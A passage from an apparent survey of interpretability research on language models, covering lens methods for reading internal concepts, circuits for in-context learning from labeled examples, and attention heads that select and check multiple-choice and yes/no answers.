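Most of the chosen heads were in the first half of this range. To check that the lens vectors were special, the researchers randomly rotated all of them together, which preserves the angles between them. When they repeated the procedure with the rotated vectors, they found no comparably distinctive set of heads.

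They switched off the broadcast heads and, for comparison, five random sets with the same number of heads from the same layers.

| Measure | Broadcast heads off | Random heads off |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the top 25 readout tokens that stayed in the top 25, at the most affected layers | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Positions where the most likely next token changed | 5% | 2% |
| Rate of reporting an injected concept (0.54 with all heads on) | 0.09 | No drop |

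In the first test, about 17 of the 25 tokens remained without the broadcast heads, compared with 21 or 22 without the random heads. The table shows the layers with the largest effect, so the average effect across layers was smaller. Most of the readout does not depend on the broadcast heads, perhaps because the layers compute much of it locally at each position.

The third test shows a larger effect. Gurnee and colleagues told the model that someone might have planted a thought in its activations, added a lens vector such as "lightning" throughout the user's message, and asked the model what it detected. To answer correctly, the model had to carry the concept from the message to its reply. It rarely did so without the broadcast heads. Removing random heads instead made no such difference, which is good evidence that the chosen heads carry this kind of content between positions. But none of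 these tests used the word lists, so it is still unclear whether the same heads bring "shark" to the comma.

Attention's value and output matrices were much more closely aligned with the lens vectors than its query and key matrices. So heads more often copy lens content than use it to determine where they attend. MLP layers also amplified lens vectors, up to about ten times as much as random directions. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* found strong amplification in the open model Qwen3.6-27B too, particularly in later layers.

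### What the lens misses

The lens has vectors only for concepts whose names are single tokens. It shows "blackmail" as "black", and it has no vector for an animal whose name the tokenizer splits. Barez and colleagues point out that a reader who sees only "photo" can't tell whether it stands for photoperiodism or something else.

Gurnee and colleagues propose a partial solution, the template lens. It derives a direction for a whole word from about 12,700 common words and short passages that lead up to each. Researchers can use it to read and swap longer words such as "Tchaikovsky", but it sometimes skips ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does.

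The size of the space that the lens describes also depends partly on a choice. There are more lens vectors than dimensions, so combinations of them can represent almost any vector. Gurnee and colleagues therefore count only the part of a vector that they can reproduce by adding a few lens vectors with positive weights. They usually allow up to 25, a limit they call "somewhat arbitrary". With this limit, the lens accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the model's vectors.

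The noise in early layers could mean that these layers contain no concepts the model could put into words, or that the lens can't read them. An experiment that doesn't rely on the lens suggests that something changes around layer 38. Gurnee and colleagues replaced a country's embedding with a mixture of two countries' embeddings. As they changed the proportions, the vector in early layers moved smoothly from one country to the other. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country, then switched sharply to the other.

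Even so, early layers contain more than the original J-lens shows. The R-lens changes how the Jacobian is calculated, for example by holding the model's rescaling fixed, to stop errors from accumulating over many layers. At the word "Verona", it ranked "Italy" first around layer 5 (a layer number, not a percentage), where the J-lens ranked it below 1,000th. In nearly all the models tested, removing the R-lens directions for intermediate concepts also harmed two-step answers more than removing the J-lens directions did. The R-lens did not improve readouts in the smallest models.

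In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, introduced a further revision, the J++ lens. The original lens gives every position equal weight, although some positions produce very noisy Jacobians. The new version sorts each layer's vectors into clusters, eight of them according to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), and averages the Jacobian within each:

J++ = w₁J₁ + w₂J₂ + … + w₈J₈

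The learned weights w mostly serve to discard clusters that give poor readouts. The J++ lens also includes the R-lens changes and filters out spurious tokens. In Ayonrinde and Lindsey's tests, it found intermediate concepts more reliably than either earlier lens, though they describe this result as preliminary.

### Tests on open models

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, concludes that there is compelling evidence that models store intermediate results in a shared space and that the lens can partly read it. The review describes the evidence as less convincing for the detailed claims about the space's structure, including the list and broadcast results. It suggests that some of this evidence may have other explanations or may not generalize to other models.

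The reviewer and two collaborators repeated several experiments on Qwen3.6-27B, but not those on lists or broadcast heads. They reproduced the results on misspelled words and on questions in other languages, and found a weak effect when they swapped the item a model was about to name. The tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, possibly because of limits in the model's abilities or mistakes in the setup.

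On two-step facts, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. The reviewer suspects that the questions were too easy and that pairs such as France and Paris were linearly related in the model. Swapping "France" would then partly swap "Paris" too, so it wouldn't show that the model takes two steps. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concept took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer, which is evidence against this explanation for that model.

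The concepts the lens can detect also depend on the model's vocabulary. Qwen's includes single Chinese tokens that mean "what does it mean", and these appeared in the readout on puns, crossword clues and other ambiguous text. When the reviewer's team subtracted these tokens' lens vectors, the model recognized puns and rhymes less often. An English vocabulary would have no single token for this concept, so the lens would miss it.

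The J-lens may not work at all in small models. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found that the J-lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did in all 11 layers tested, and fitting it on 150 texts instead of 30 made almost no difference. The J-lens also does poorly on this kind of measure in Claude when the answer is the next token, but in GPT-2 it also did worse than the logit lens on a second test, which was chosen because the theory behind the J-lens predicts that it should do better there.

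## Learning a classification from examples in the prompt

Unlike the word lists, a prompt with labeled examples includes the names of its categories: "Review: A joyless mess. Sentiment: Negative. Review: Warm and very funny. Sentiment: Positive. Review: I left the cinema smiling. Sentiment:". Most language models continue with "Positive", without any change to their parameters. Researchers call this few-shot in-context learning.

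Film reviews make the task easy, because a model that ignored both examples could still guess "Positive" from the word "smiling". Researchers therefore have to trace the information inside the model or change the labels to find out what the examples contribute.

### Label words as anchors

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Label Words are Anchors*, proposed an account with two steps (this is a different group from the one that studied "Mary and John"):

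1. In early layers, each label word attends to the review before it and gathers information about that example.
2. In later layers, the final position attends to the label words and uses what they have gathered to predict the next label.

They arrived at this by estimating how much each attention weight matters to the prediction:

importance(i, j) = | sum over heads of weight(i, j) × change in loss per unit change in weight(i, j) |

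In GPT-2 XL, the connections from the reviews to the label words were important in early layers, and those from the label words to the final position dominated in later layers.

To test the first step, Wang and colleagues stopped the label words from attending to anything before them, in five layers at a time. Blocking the first five of the model's 48 layers changed its answers substantially. Blocking the last five made almost no difference, and neither did blocking randomly chosen words that weren't labels. GPT-J gave similar results.

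This shows that label words need early access to the preceding text, but it doesn't show what they take from it. In one example, a news article labelled "World", the model without the block gave its highest scores to "World", "Technology" and "Politics". With the first five layers blocked, "World" still scored higher than the other three labels, but the model's top predictions were a line break and words such as "The". In this case the block damaged the model's information about what kind of word comes next more than its choice of topic.

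Part of the evidence for the second step is a correlation. In later layers, the final position's attention to the label words predicted the model's answer with a score of nearly 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In a more direct test, the researchers discarded the examples and kept only the vectors at the label words and at formatting words such as "Review:". GPT-J's average accuracy on four tasks fell only from 56.8% to 55.6%. When they kept the vectors at random words instead of the label words, accuracy fell to 31.5%, although the best of 20 random sets reached 52.3%. The formatting words were also needed, because without them the model favored common words such as "the".

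These models were not good at the task. With one example per class, GPT-2 XL classified 61% of film reviews correctly, against 50% for guessing. A further experiment on LLaMA 33B is more convincing because it used the labels "A" and "B", which have no connection to sentiment. With eight examples per class, its accuracy was 83%, and blocking had the same pattern of effects.

### Sentences labeled "foo" and "bar"

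Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced the same task in more detail in three newer open models, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Their examples paired sentences with arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar". They found that the vector at each label word holds two things, the identity of the label and the class of the sentence before it. Later heads use the class as a key and the label as a value, and two experiments separate them:

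- The researchers exchanged "foo" and "bar" throughout the prompt, which reverses the right answer. In Qwen, patching only the values at the label words in layers 21 to 29 reproduced 86% of the effect.
- They kept the labels but replaced one sentence with a sentence of the other class. About 80% of the resulting change ran through the keys at the label words. A replacement from the same class barely affected the answer.

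The class of the sentence is therefore an internal classification in the sense used so far. In Qwen, about 20 heads in layers 10 to 23 of 36 write it at the label words. In Llama, too, the class was almost absent from the first seven layers. The two steps occur in the order Wang and colleagues proposed, but in these models the first happens in the middle layers. Some of the damage from blocking the earliest layers in GPT-2 XL may therefore have had other causes, such as lost formatting.

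At the final position, about 90 heads compare the class of the new sentence with the stored classes and copy the labels of those that match. They work like induction heads, but match classes instead of tokens. Switching off 20 of them together roughly halved the odds of the right label, while switching off 20 random heads had almost no effect. No single head was essential, because each adds too little to the score to decide the answer.

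The attention of these heads also depends on whether any label has appeared twice. Heads in the early layers detect the repetition, and the resulting signal makes these later heads attend less to the attention sink at the start of the prompt. The table illustrates this for one head, using invented scores. The prompt has four examples. The label words after the two matching sentences score 2, and the other two label words score 0.

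| | No label repeats | Labels repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the sink | 5 | 2 |
| Weight on the sink | 0.90 | 0.31 |
| Weight on the two matching label words | 0.09 | 0.61 |
| Weight on the two other label words | 0.01 | 0.08 |

The match is equally good in both columns, but the head copies almost nothing in the first. This may explain why the second example of a class helps so much. The model retrieved the right arbitrary label about 20% of the time with one example per class, 60–80% with two, and 96% with six. The signal is stricter in some models than in others. When no label repeated, Qwen still produced a label for 10% of prompts and Llama for 67%.

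Another two dozen heads lower the score of the label that appeared most recently, much like copy suppression in GPT-2 small. Switching them off nearly tripled the average score difference in favor of the right label, but it also biased the model toward whichever label came last. These heads seem to make the model somewhat less confident but also less sensitive to the order of the examples.

### Function vectors and task vectors

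Copying a label works only if the answer is already in the prompt. After "hot → cold, tall → short, empty →", the model has to produce a new word, so something must make it produce opposites. Two groups showed in 2023 that a single vector can do this.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built theirs from the outputs of attention heads:

1. For each head, average its output at the last position over many prompts that demonstrate the task. Call this average ā.
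2. Run the model on prompts in which the example answers are shuffled, so that they no longer demonstrate the task. Replace one head's output with ā and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
3. Choose the heads with the largest effect across many tasks, ten in the case of GPT-J, and add up their averages for the task in question:

function vector = ā₁ + ā₂ + … + ā₁₀

The prompts in the first step all end in different words, so the vector can't contain the answer to any one of them. The researchers added the vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, including antonyms, capital cities and English-to-French translation.

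| | No examples | Examples with shuffled answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 39.1% |
| GPT-J with the function vector | 57.5% | 90.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2% | 52.3% |
| Llama 2 70B with the function vector | 83.8% | 96.5% |

The figures count only words the model gets right with ten proper examples, so they measure how much of that ability the vector restores. The vector also works in ordinary sentences. After 'The word "x", means', GPT-J gave an antonym 1.5% of the time without the vector and 55.2% with it. Adding the vector in late layers had much less effect, which suggests that it triggers a computation in the layers that follow rather than directly raising the answer's score.

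Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used a simpler method. They gave the model a prompt such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →" and recorded the whole vector at the last arrow in a middle layer. They then ran the model on "Corn →" alone and replaced the vector at the arrow with the recorded one. Across 18 tasks, the models kept about 80–90% of the accuracy they had with examples, compared with 10–20% when they had neither examples nor the vector.

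The vector can override examples in the prompt. When the examples showed the next letter of the alphabet but the vector came from a capitalization task, LLaMA capitalized the letter 77% of the time. Hendel and colleagues tested simple tasks with one-token answers and did not explain how the model forms the vector.

Later work has begun to fill that gap. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt. According to *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025), vectors that can transfer a task form only at certain tokens, although a probe can identify the task throughout the prompt. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that task vectors from a larger model improved the classification accuracy of smaller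 ones by 6.4%.

### Induction heads or function-vector heads

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads drive in-context learning. To test this, *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with the heads that contribute most to function vectors, in 12 models with 70 million to seven billion parameters. The top 2% of heads of each kind did not overlap in seven of the models and overlapped by 5–15% in the others. But the function-vector heads had higher induction scores than about 90–95% of all heads, so switching off one kind can partly remove the other's contribution.

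To separate the effects of induction heads and function-vector heads, the researchers switched off each kind while sparing the top heads of the other. They measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples each. In models with more than a billion parameters, switching off the remaining induction heads lowered accuracy about as little as switching off random heads, while switching off the remaining function-vector heads still lowered it a lot. The gap grew with model size, and in the smallest model both kinds mattered about equally.

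Part of the disagreement with Olsson and colleagues comes from what each group measured. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. By that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with over 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank in larger ones. Using earlier text to predict ordinary prose seems to be a different ability from inferring a task from ten examples.

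The way Yin and Steinhardt selected heads also favors function-vector heads. They chose function-vector heads for their effect on tasks of the same general type as the evaluation tasks, though not the same ones. They chose induction heads by their attention on repeated random tokens, a test that misses heads that match more loosely. The heads that Gao and Gao describe, which match the class of a sentence, could score low on this test even though they use the same kind of mechanism as induction heads.

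Induction heads and function-vector heads are also connected in training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads started with high induction scores that later declined, and no head changed from a function-vector head to an induction head. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may be a step toward the more complex function-vector mechanism. They also consider whether these heads do both jobs, but think this fits their ablation results less well.

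### Random labels and flipped labels

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) reports the effect of replacing the labels in 16 examples with random ones. Across models with up to 175 billion parameters, performance usually fell by only 0–5 percentage points, much less than would be expected if the models learned the classification from the examples. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple-choice tasks, although GPT-J lost nearly 14 points on financial news.

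Other changes lowered performance more. When models had to choose a label directly, they scored 5–16 points lower with random English words as labels than with random labels from the correct set. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences usually lowered performance by 3–16 points. The examples seem to help largely by showing which labels are possible, what the texts are like and how the prompt is laid out. Min and colleagues took their results to suggest that models don't learn new tasks from a prompt, if learning means picking up the pairing of texts and labels.

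Random labels are a weak test of this, however, because they contradict themselves. Half of the positive reviews still have the label "Positive", so the examples offer no consistent alternative to what the words normally mean. Flipped labels do, because every positive review has the label "Negative". A simple model shows the difference. For a new positive review, let

score("Positive") − score("Negative") = m + e × (share of correct labels − share of wrong labels)

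where m is the contribution from the labels' ordinary meaning and e is the strength of the evidence from the examples. The table uses invented values.

| Labels in the examples | Weak use of examples (m = 2, e = 1) | Strong use of examples (m = 2, e = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 3 | 6 |
| Half wrong | 2 | 2 |
| All flipped | 1 | −2 |

With random labels, both models still answer "Positive", even though one of them relies heavily on its examples. Only flipped labels tell them apart.

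Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, ran this test with 16 examples per class. They scored answers against the true labels, so a model that follows flipped examples should score below 50%. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, while that of small models changed little. Larger models also lost less accuracy than small ones when "foo" and "bar" replaced meaningful labels. One theoretical explanation, in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024), is that small models rely mainly on a text's most important features, while larger ones use more features and so are more easily distracted by noise in the examples.

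Size is not the only factor. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 fell only to about chance with flipped labels, and OpenAI has not published the size of text-davinci-002. Training on instructions also matters. The accuracy of Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31%, but the versions trained to follow instructions never fell clearly below chance. The same training improved performance with "foo" and "bar", so it seems to have strengthened the models' use of examples, but strengthened their reliance on ordinary word meanings more.

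Recent results on smaller models are mixed. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight open models with one to 12 billion parameters and concluded that they cannot flip their labels. But on film reviews with eight examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 92.5% with correct labels and 47.4% with flipped ones. So it followed the flipped labels about half the time, even though the prompt also told it to classify the sentiment as positive or negative. The paper's main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero. This rate is uninformative because it counts only answers that match both the true label and its opposite, and no answer can match both.

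Other studies suggest that whether a model learns flipped labels depends heavily on the task and the number of examples. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a model learned flipped labels for financial news, but needed many more examples than it did to adopt a persona. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that even models with just over a billion parameters learned some flipped tasks. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) tested a question about whether a route returns to its start, with "yes" and "no" reversed, and found that prompting alone worked badly while fine-tuning worked much better.

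Gao and Gao's circuit may explain the effect of size. When the labels were meaningful words, the same kinds of heads produced the part of the answer that follows the examples, and other parts of the model produced the part that follows word meaning. In one model family, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, the heads that suppress recent labels also reduced the influence of word meaning, and did so more strongly in models that followed flipped labels better.

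### Whether the category is learned or selected

A model that labels a positive review "foo" must have learned something from the prompt, because nothing in its training links "foo" to praise. It may have learned only which word to use for a distinction it could already make. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) treats recognizing a task and learning its labels as separate processes, carried out by different attention heads.

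Liu (2026) tested the effect of misleading labels in *In-Context Fixation* by giving models eight short descriptions of animals, all labeled "cat". When the next description was of a dog, Qwen3-8B chose "dog" over "cat" 0% of the time, compared with 86% when the labels were balanced. Always answering "cat" is a reasonable inference from eight such examples, so this result alone doesn't show that the model failed to classify the dog. But in Llama-3.2-1B, the middle layers scored "dog" above "cat" almost every time, and later layers reversed the order. The model had apparently recognized the dog before the examples determined its answer.

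The examples can also restrict the answer to nonsense labels. When the eight examples used five such labels, four models gave those labels a total probability of 42–67%, and "dog" less than 0.2%. This fits Min and colleagues' finding that the examples show the model which answers are possible.

Gao and Gao found more direct evidence that models select categories they already represent. The models they tested never learned to sort words by their third letter, or to follow certain rules about digits, however many examples the prompt contained. Gao and Gao could not find these categories as directions in the vectors at the final position. When they wrote the missing class into the vectors by hand, accuracy rose from 50% to 71%. This suggests that the heads that match classes and copy labels could do at least part of the task once the category was represented.

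Larger models may be able to do more than select a category they already have. Wei and colleagues found that sufficiently large models could classify lists of numbers by a linear rule that they had to infer from the examples. Such a rule is unlikely to match an existing category, so the models must have worked out at least part of the boundary from the prompt.

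## Judging whether an answer is right

To answer a multiple-choice question, a model has to pick an option and then write its letter. Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The prompt ended with "Answer: (", and Haiku continued with "B". An earlier trace had shown that attention carried "B" from the list to the output, but not why the model chose that letter.

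The letter "B" comes before "1945", so the mask prevents the vector at "B" from containing any information about the date. The model has to judge the option at a later position. Kamath and colleagues expected it to do so in four steps:

1. Attention copies "B" to the position of "1945".
2. A "correct answer" feature becomes active there.
3. At the final position, a head's query matches this feature, and its OV circuit copies "B".
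4. Later heads use the copied "B" to attend to the letter itself.

They used QK attribution, which splits an attention score into contributions from pairs of features, and found the match in step 3 in a fairly small set of heads. "Correct answer" features in the keys interacted with the query's bias, which is the same in any text, and with features for being about to answer a multiple-choice question. These heads therefore tend to attend to correct answers in any text, and more strongly in multiple-choice questions. Suppose the bias adds 2 to the score of "1945", the multiple-choice feature adds 3, and the other two dates score 0. "1945" then gets 99% of the attention given to the three dates. With the bias alone, it would get 79%.

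To test this, the researchers changed the "correct answer" feature in the keys. Haiku's answer moved to A when they reduced the feature for option B and added it to option A, and moved to C when they added it to option C instead. Each change covered every token from the start of one option's content to the start of the next option's, including the line break and the next letter, so the test doesn't show that the mark is only at the date.

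It is also unclear how Haiku determines that 1945 is correct. The "correct answer" feature seems to draw on features for 1945 as the end of the war and on features for "end of World War 2" in the question, but the autoencoder's error terms hid the information arriving from other positions. The trace shows how the model finds an option it has already marked as correct, but it is missing the step where the model uses historical knowledge to mark that option.

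### The option first, then the letter

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, studied the same task in Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. They found "correct letter" heads, which attend from the final position to the correct answer's letter, not its content. These heads depend on other heads that do attend to the correct answer's content and change the correct letter heads' queries, much as step 4 predicts. The finding therefore seems consistent with the account of Haiku.

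The correct letter heads seem to identify a letter partly by its position in the list. Lieberum and colleagues reduced the heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without loss on ordinary questions. When they replaced A to D with random capital letters, the reduced version recovered only a third to a half of what it should have, so the heads must also use something specific to the usual letters.

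Picking the right answer and naming its letter are separate abilities. On a standard exam with four options per question, a seven-billion-parameter Chinchilla model scored 32% when researchers compared the probabilities it gave to the answer texts, but 26% when it had to give the letter, about the same as guessing. The large Chinchilla model scored 65% with the answer texts and 68% with the letters.

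Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, separated the two steps in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B. They trained probes to read the winning option from the vectors, then shuffled the letters while keeping the options in the same order. At the line break after the last option, a probe could still read the winning option's position but not its new letter. Close to the answer, the reverse was true.

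Wong and colleagues also ran a test that resembles the steering of Haiku. They trained a probe for whether an option is correct, then changed the vectors at the line breaks after the options along the probe's direction only. Unlike in the steering of Haiku, the new values came from real prompts. Suppose the right answer, "white", is option A in one prompt and option B in another. Copying the values from the first prompt to the second by letter marks option A as correct, although its content is wrong. This restored 87% of the original preference for "A" in Llama and 45% in Qwen. Copying the values by content, from "white" to "white", had almost no effect, as expected if the direction marks an option as correct.

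A probe for the winning option's position was accurate at the last line break, but patching its directions there had almost no effect on the answer. The same kind of patch became effective only at the final "(".

In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) found a similar order of events in OLMo 7B Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. A single attention head in layer 24 was largely responsible for the choice of option. When the options were labelled Q, Z, R and X, the model first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which were not in the prompt, and switched to the correct letters at layer 29. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that layer 24 encodes the position of the answer and layer 29 encodes the letter at that position.

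### Heads that attend to the end of the right option

Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2024), in *Listening to the Wise Few*, searched 24 open models for heads that select an option and copy it. They scored each option by

score of option i = query at the last token · key at the line break after option i

and left out the rotary encoding. Every model had heads whose highest score usually fell on the right option. Switching off all such heads in Llama 3.1 8B lowered its accuracy to near chance.

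One of these heads often did better than the full model. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Llama 3.1 8B chose the right letter 39.2% of the time, while its best head picked the right option 64.0% of the time. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the figures were 59.1% and 62.5%. The researchers used a small labeled sample to choose the head, an advantage the model didn't have. Adding worked examples to the prompt narrowed the gap, so the model was partly failing at the answer format.

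The heads also worked on questions that require no knowledge. In one set, the right option repeated a word from the question, and the best 20 heads in Llama 3.1 8B each scored at least 98.5% in English, Italian, French and Russian. The heads seem to select the option that fits the question, whether or not that involves a judgment about facts.

### True or merely chosen

The "correct answer" feature could mark the option that is true or the option that the model is about to choose. The two options are the same whenever the model answers correctly, as Haiku did.

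In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) took questions that four open models answered correctly and added a passage arguing for a wrong option. They then examined the models' internals on the questions where the passage had changed the answer. A few attention heads in the middle layers, which the researchers call decision heads, copied whichever option they attended to. For the main decision head in Llama 3, restoring only the attention pattern from the run without the passage raised the probability of the right option by 42 percentage points on average. Restoring the head's whole output raised it by 47 points, so the passage worked mainly by changing where the head attended.

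That attention depended largely on a single direction in the vectors of the options. When Sun and colleagues added this direction to the keys of any option, the model chose that option more often. Earlier heads that attend to keywords in the passage write the direction at the wrong option. So in these models, the direction marks the option the model will choose, whether or not it is true. Haiku's feature may work the same way. Steering it moved the answer to 1776 or 1865, which we would expect whether the feature marks the correct option or the one the model will choose.

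However, probes on the inputs to the decision heads' keys could still distinguish the originally correct option from the promoted one. A small learned correction to the keys raised accuracy on the misleading prompts by 12 to 41 percentage points, depending on the model, and preserved at least 95% of the correct decisions on ordinary prompts.

*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) tested whether different misleading cues, such as a suggested answer, act through the same heads. The researchers ranked heads using three kinds of cue, then patched the top-ranked heads on the fourth. The top two heads in a Llama model and the top three in Gemma 9B were the same whichever cue they left out. But in four of five models, switching off the top-ranked head hardly reduced how often the model followed a cue, compared with switching off a random head. Other heads may compensate, as they do for the name movers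 in GPT-2 small.

### The answer-selection head on ordinary text

Multiple-choice questions make up little of a model's training text, so an attention head is unlikely to be used only for them. Luger and colleagues examined one of Haiku's answer-selection heads on ordinary text, and none of the passages where it was most active contained a multiple-choice question.

In the examples Luger and colleagues traced, the OV circuit always copied content stored at the attended token. The QK circuit matched a key feature marking some content as relevant with a query feature indicating that the model is about to produce such content. In a multiple-choice question, the relevant content is the correct answer. The researchers found the same pattern in a function that classifies sentiment and in a dialogue between two speakers. They describe the head as helping the model repeat earlier content by identifying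 what the model is about to mention.

Each setting involved different features. For instance, the query feature for multiple-choice answers was never active together with the key feature for sentiment. The head could therefore have one general job or many separate jobs that happen to share a structure.

Luger and colleagues passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key matrix and looked for other features that ended up close to it. The closest ones also marked relevant content, in a broader range of texts. In the residual stream, these features were nearly perpendicular to "correct answer". An invented example shows how a head can make such features similar. Suppose "correct answer" is (3, 0, 1) and a feature for the next speaker is (0, 3, 1). Their cosine similarity is 0.1. If the key matrix shrinks the first two numbers to a tenth, the vectors become (0.3, 0, 1) and (0, 0.3,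 1), and their similarity rises to 0.92. A single query direction can now match both. The query matrix made its features more similar in the same way.

This is the main reason Luger and colleagues think the head does one job. A plot of the head's queries, keys and outputs also showed one continuous cloud instead of separate clusters, but such a plot shows only the directions with the most variation, so it could miss a division.

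They are not fully convinced, because they traced only a handful of examples and did not survey the head systematically. Their description is also too vague to test. "Copies relevant content" could describe an induction head too, and few examples of copying would clearly contradict it. A better description would have to predict which content the head ignores.

### Yellow bananas and red bananas

Some questions offer no options to choose from. Kamath and colleagues asked Haiku to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" It answered "Yes", and "No" when they replaced "yellow" with "red". They expected the model to work out the color of a banana and then compare it with the color in the question, but found no clear evidence that it did.

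They traced each answer backwards instead. "Yes" came from "correct answer" features, which came from a feature for plausible properties of things. "No" came from features for false statements about equalities, which came from a feature for discordant statements. Both routes led back to the token "banana" and similar features there, including some for nouns in general. The routes differed in which heads carried the information from "banana" to the color word.

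Concordance heads attend from the color to "banana" when the two match, and discordance heads do so when they don't. The table uses invented scores and assumes that each head can attend only to "banana" or to one other token, whose score is 0.

| | Score with "yellow" | Weight on "banana" | Score with "red" | Weight on "banana" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concordance head | 2 | 0.88 | −2 | 0.12 |
| Discordance head | −2 | 0.12 | 2 | 0.88 |

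The OV circuit of whichever head attends to "banana" then turns features of the noun into "plausible property" or "discordant statement", depending on the head, and writes the result at the color word. The QK circuit therefore determines whether the color fits the noun, whereas in the earlier cases it only determined which position to copy from.

The model still uses stored knowledge about bananas. A dot product is a comparison, and the heads' learned matrices must relate "banana" to "yellow" in some way. The researchers did not see a separate step that produces "yellow" as an answer before the comparison, but their features may have missed one.

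To test this account, Kamath and colleagues changed only these heads' queries on the yellow banana prompt, adding a "red" feature and reducing a "yellow" one. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", and the discordance heads attended more. Even a moderate intervention changed Haiku's answer from "Yes" to "No". Scaling the output of a single head of either kind was also enough to change the answer, and scaling several heads strengthened the effect.

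Changing "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads took stronger steering than changing "Yes" to "No" through the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that an answer has to meet more conditions to count as correct. Several concordance heads might each check a different aspect of a statement, while one clash is enough to reject it. They compare this to a person who immediately rejects 1,023,331 as the answer to 24 × 4, either because it is far too large or because it is odd. But a general tendency to answer "No" would produce the same asymmetry, and the banana experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations.

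### The same heads on a sum

Haiku also answers "Yes" to "18+5=23?" and "No" to "18+6=23?". The same concordance and discordance heads responded to these sums by attending from "23" to the second number. At "23", features for numbers 5 apart contributed to the query. Together with the feature for "5", they raised the concordance heads' attention scores and lowered the discordance heads' scores. Together with the feature for "6", they had the opposite effect.

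Here too, Kamath and colleagues saw no clear evidence that the model computes the sum, 23 or 24, and then compares it with the stated answer. It seems to detect that 18 and 23 are five apart and check whether the second number matches that difference. Arguably the model still computes and compares, but with a difference instead of a sum. The evidence is weaker than in the banana example because it comes from attention patterns and attributions, without a reported intervention.

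The heads' involvement in both questions suggests a general check. *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (2025) found related evidence in open models. Using 1,000 right and wrong sums, it identified a direction for judging arithmetic that correlated with a more general direction for judgments, at 0.99 in Qwen2.5-14B and above 0.78 in every model tested. A shared direction doesn't require shared heads, because different checks could write their results along the same direction.

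### Checking an answer and computing one

Checking an answer may be easier than producing one. *The Future of Facts* (2026) compares checking to picking a name from a list, and answering to remembering the name. A check usually ends in a choice between a few tokens, such as "True" and "False", while an answer may need a whole sequence of tokens, each of which could introduce an error.

In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models judged the steps of their own solutions to difficult math problems, and each agreed with human graders on a larger share of steps than it had gotten right. But this comparison favors checking. If 70% of a model's steps are right, it can agree with the graders 70% of the time by approving every step, so only agreement above 70% reflects an ability to find errors.

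Language models can be much worse at checking simple sums than at computing them. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) gave four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters short worked solutions, such as "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." The models could usually detect an error in one of the two numbers, although the weakest, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, managed only about 60%. When both numbers were wrong in the same way, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples", Qwen's accuracy fell to 12% and the other models also had great difficulty, even though all four computed the sum correctly every time.

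The models relied on attention heads that Bertolazzi and colleagues call consistency heads, which attend strongly when the digits of the two numbers agree. When the researchers replaced the outputs of six of these heads with outputs from a prompt containing a single error, Qwen became much better at rejecting the consistent error. For comparison, they also replaced the outputs of six random heads.

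Kamath and colleagues see a parallel between the consistency heads and their concordance heads, but the consistency heads compare two written copies of a number. "18+5=23?" contains no second copy of the answer, so Haiku's concordance heads must relate the answer to the numbers in the sum. Neither experiment tested whether Haiku would also miss a consistent error.

The small models failed because the correct sum became available too late for the check. The consistency heads are in the lower and middle layers, but a probe could read the sum only in the higher ones. Landmark recognition in models that read images is similarly late. To get around the delay, Bertolazzi and colleagues took Qwen's layer 22 vector at the first digit of the result and added it to the layer 1 vector at the second digit. Accuracy on consistent errors rose by about 81 percentage points, without a marked loss on single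 errors.

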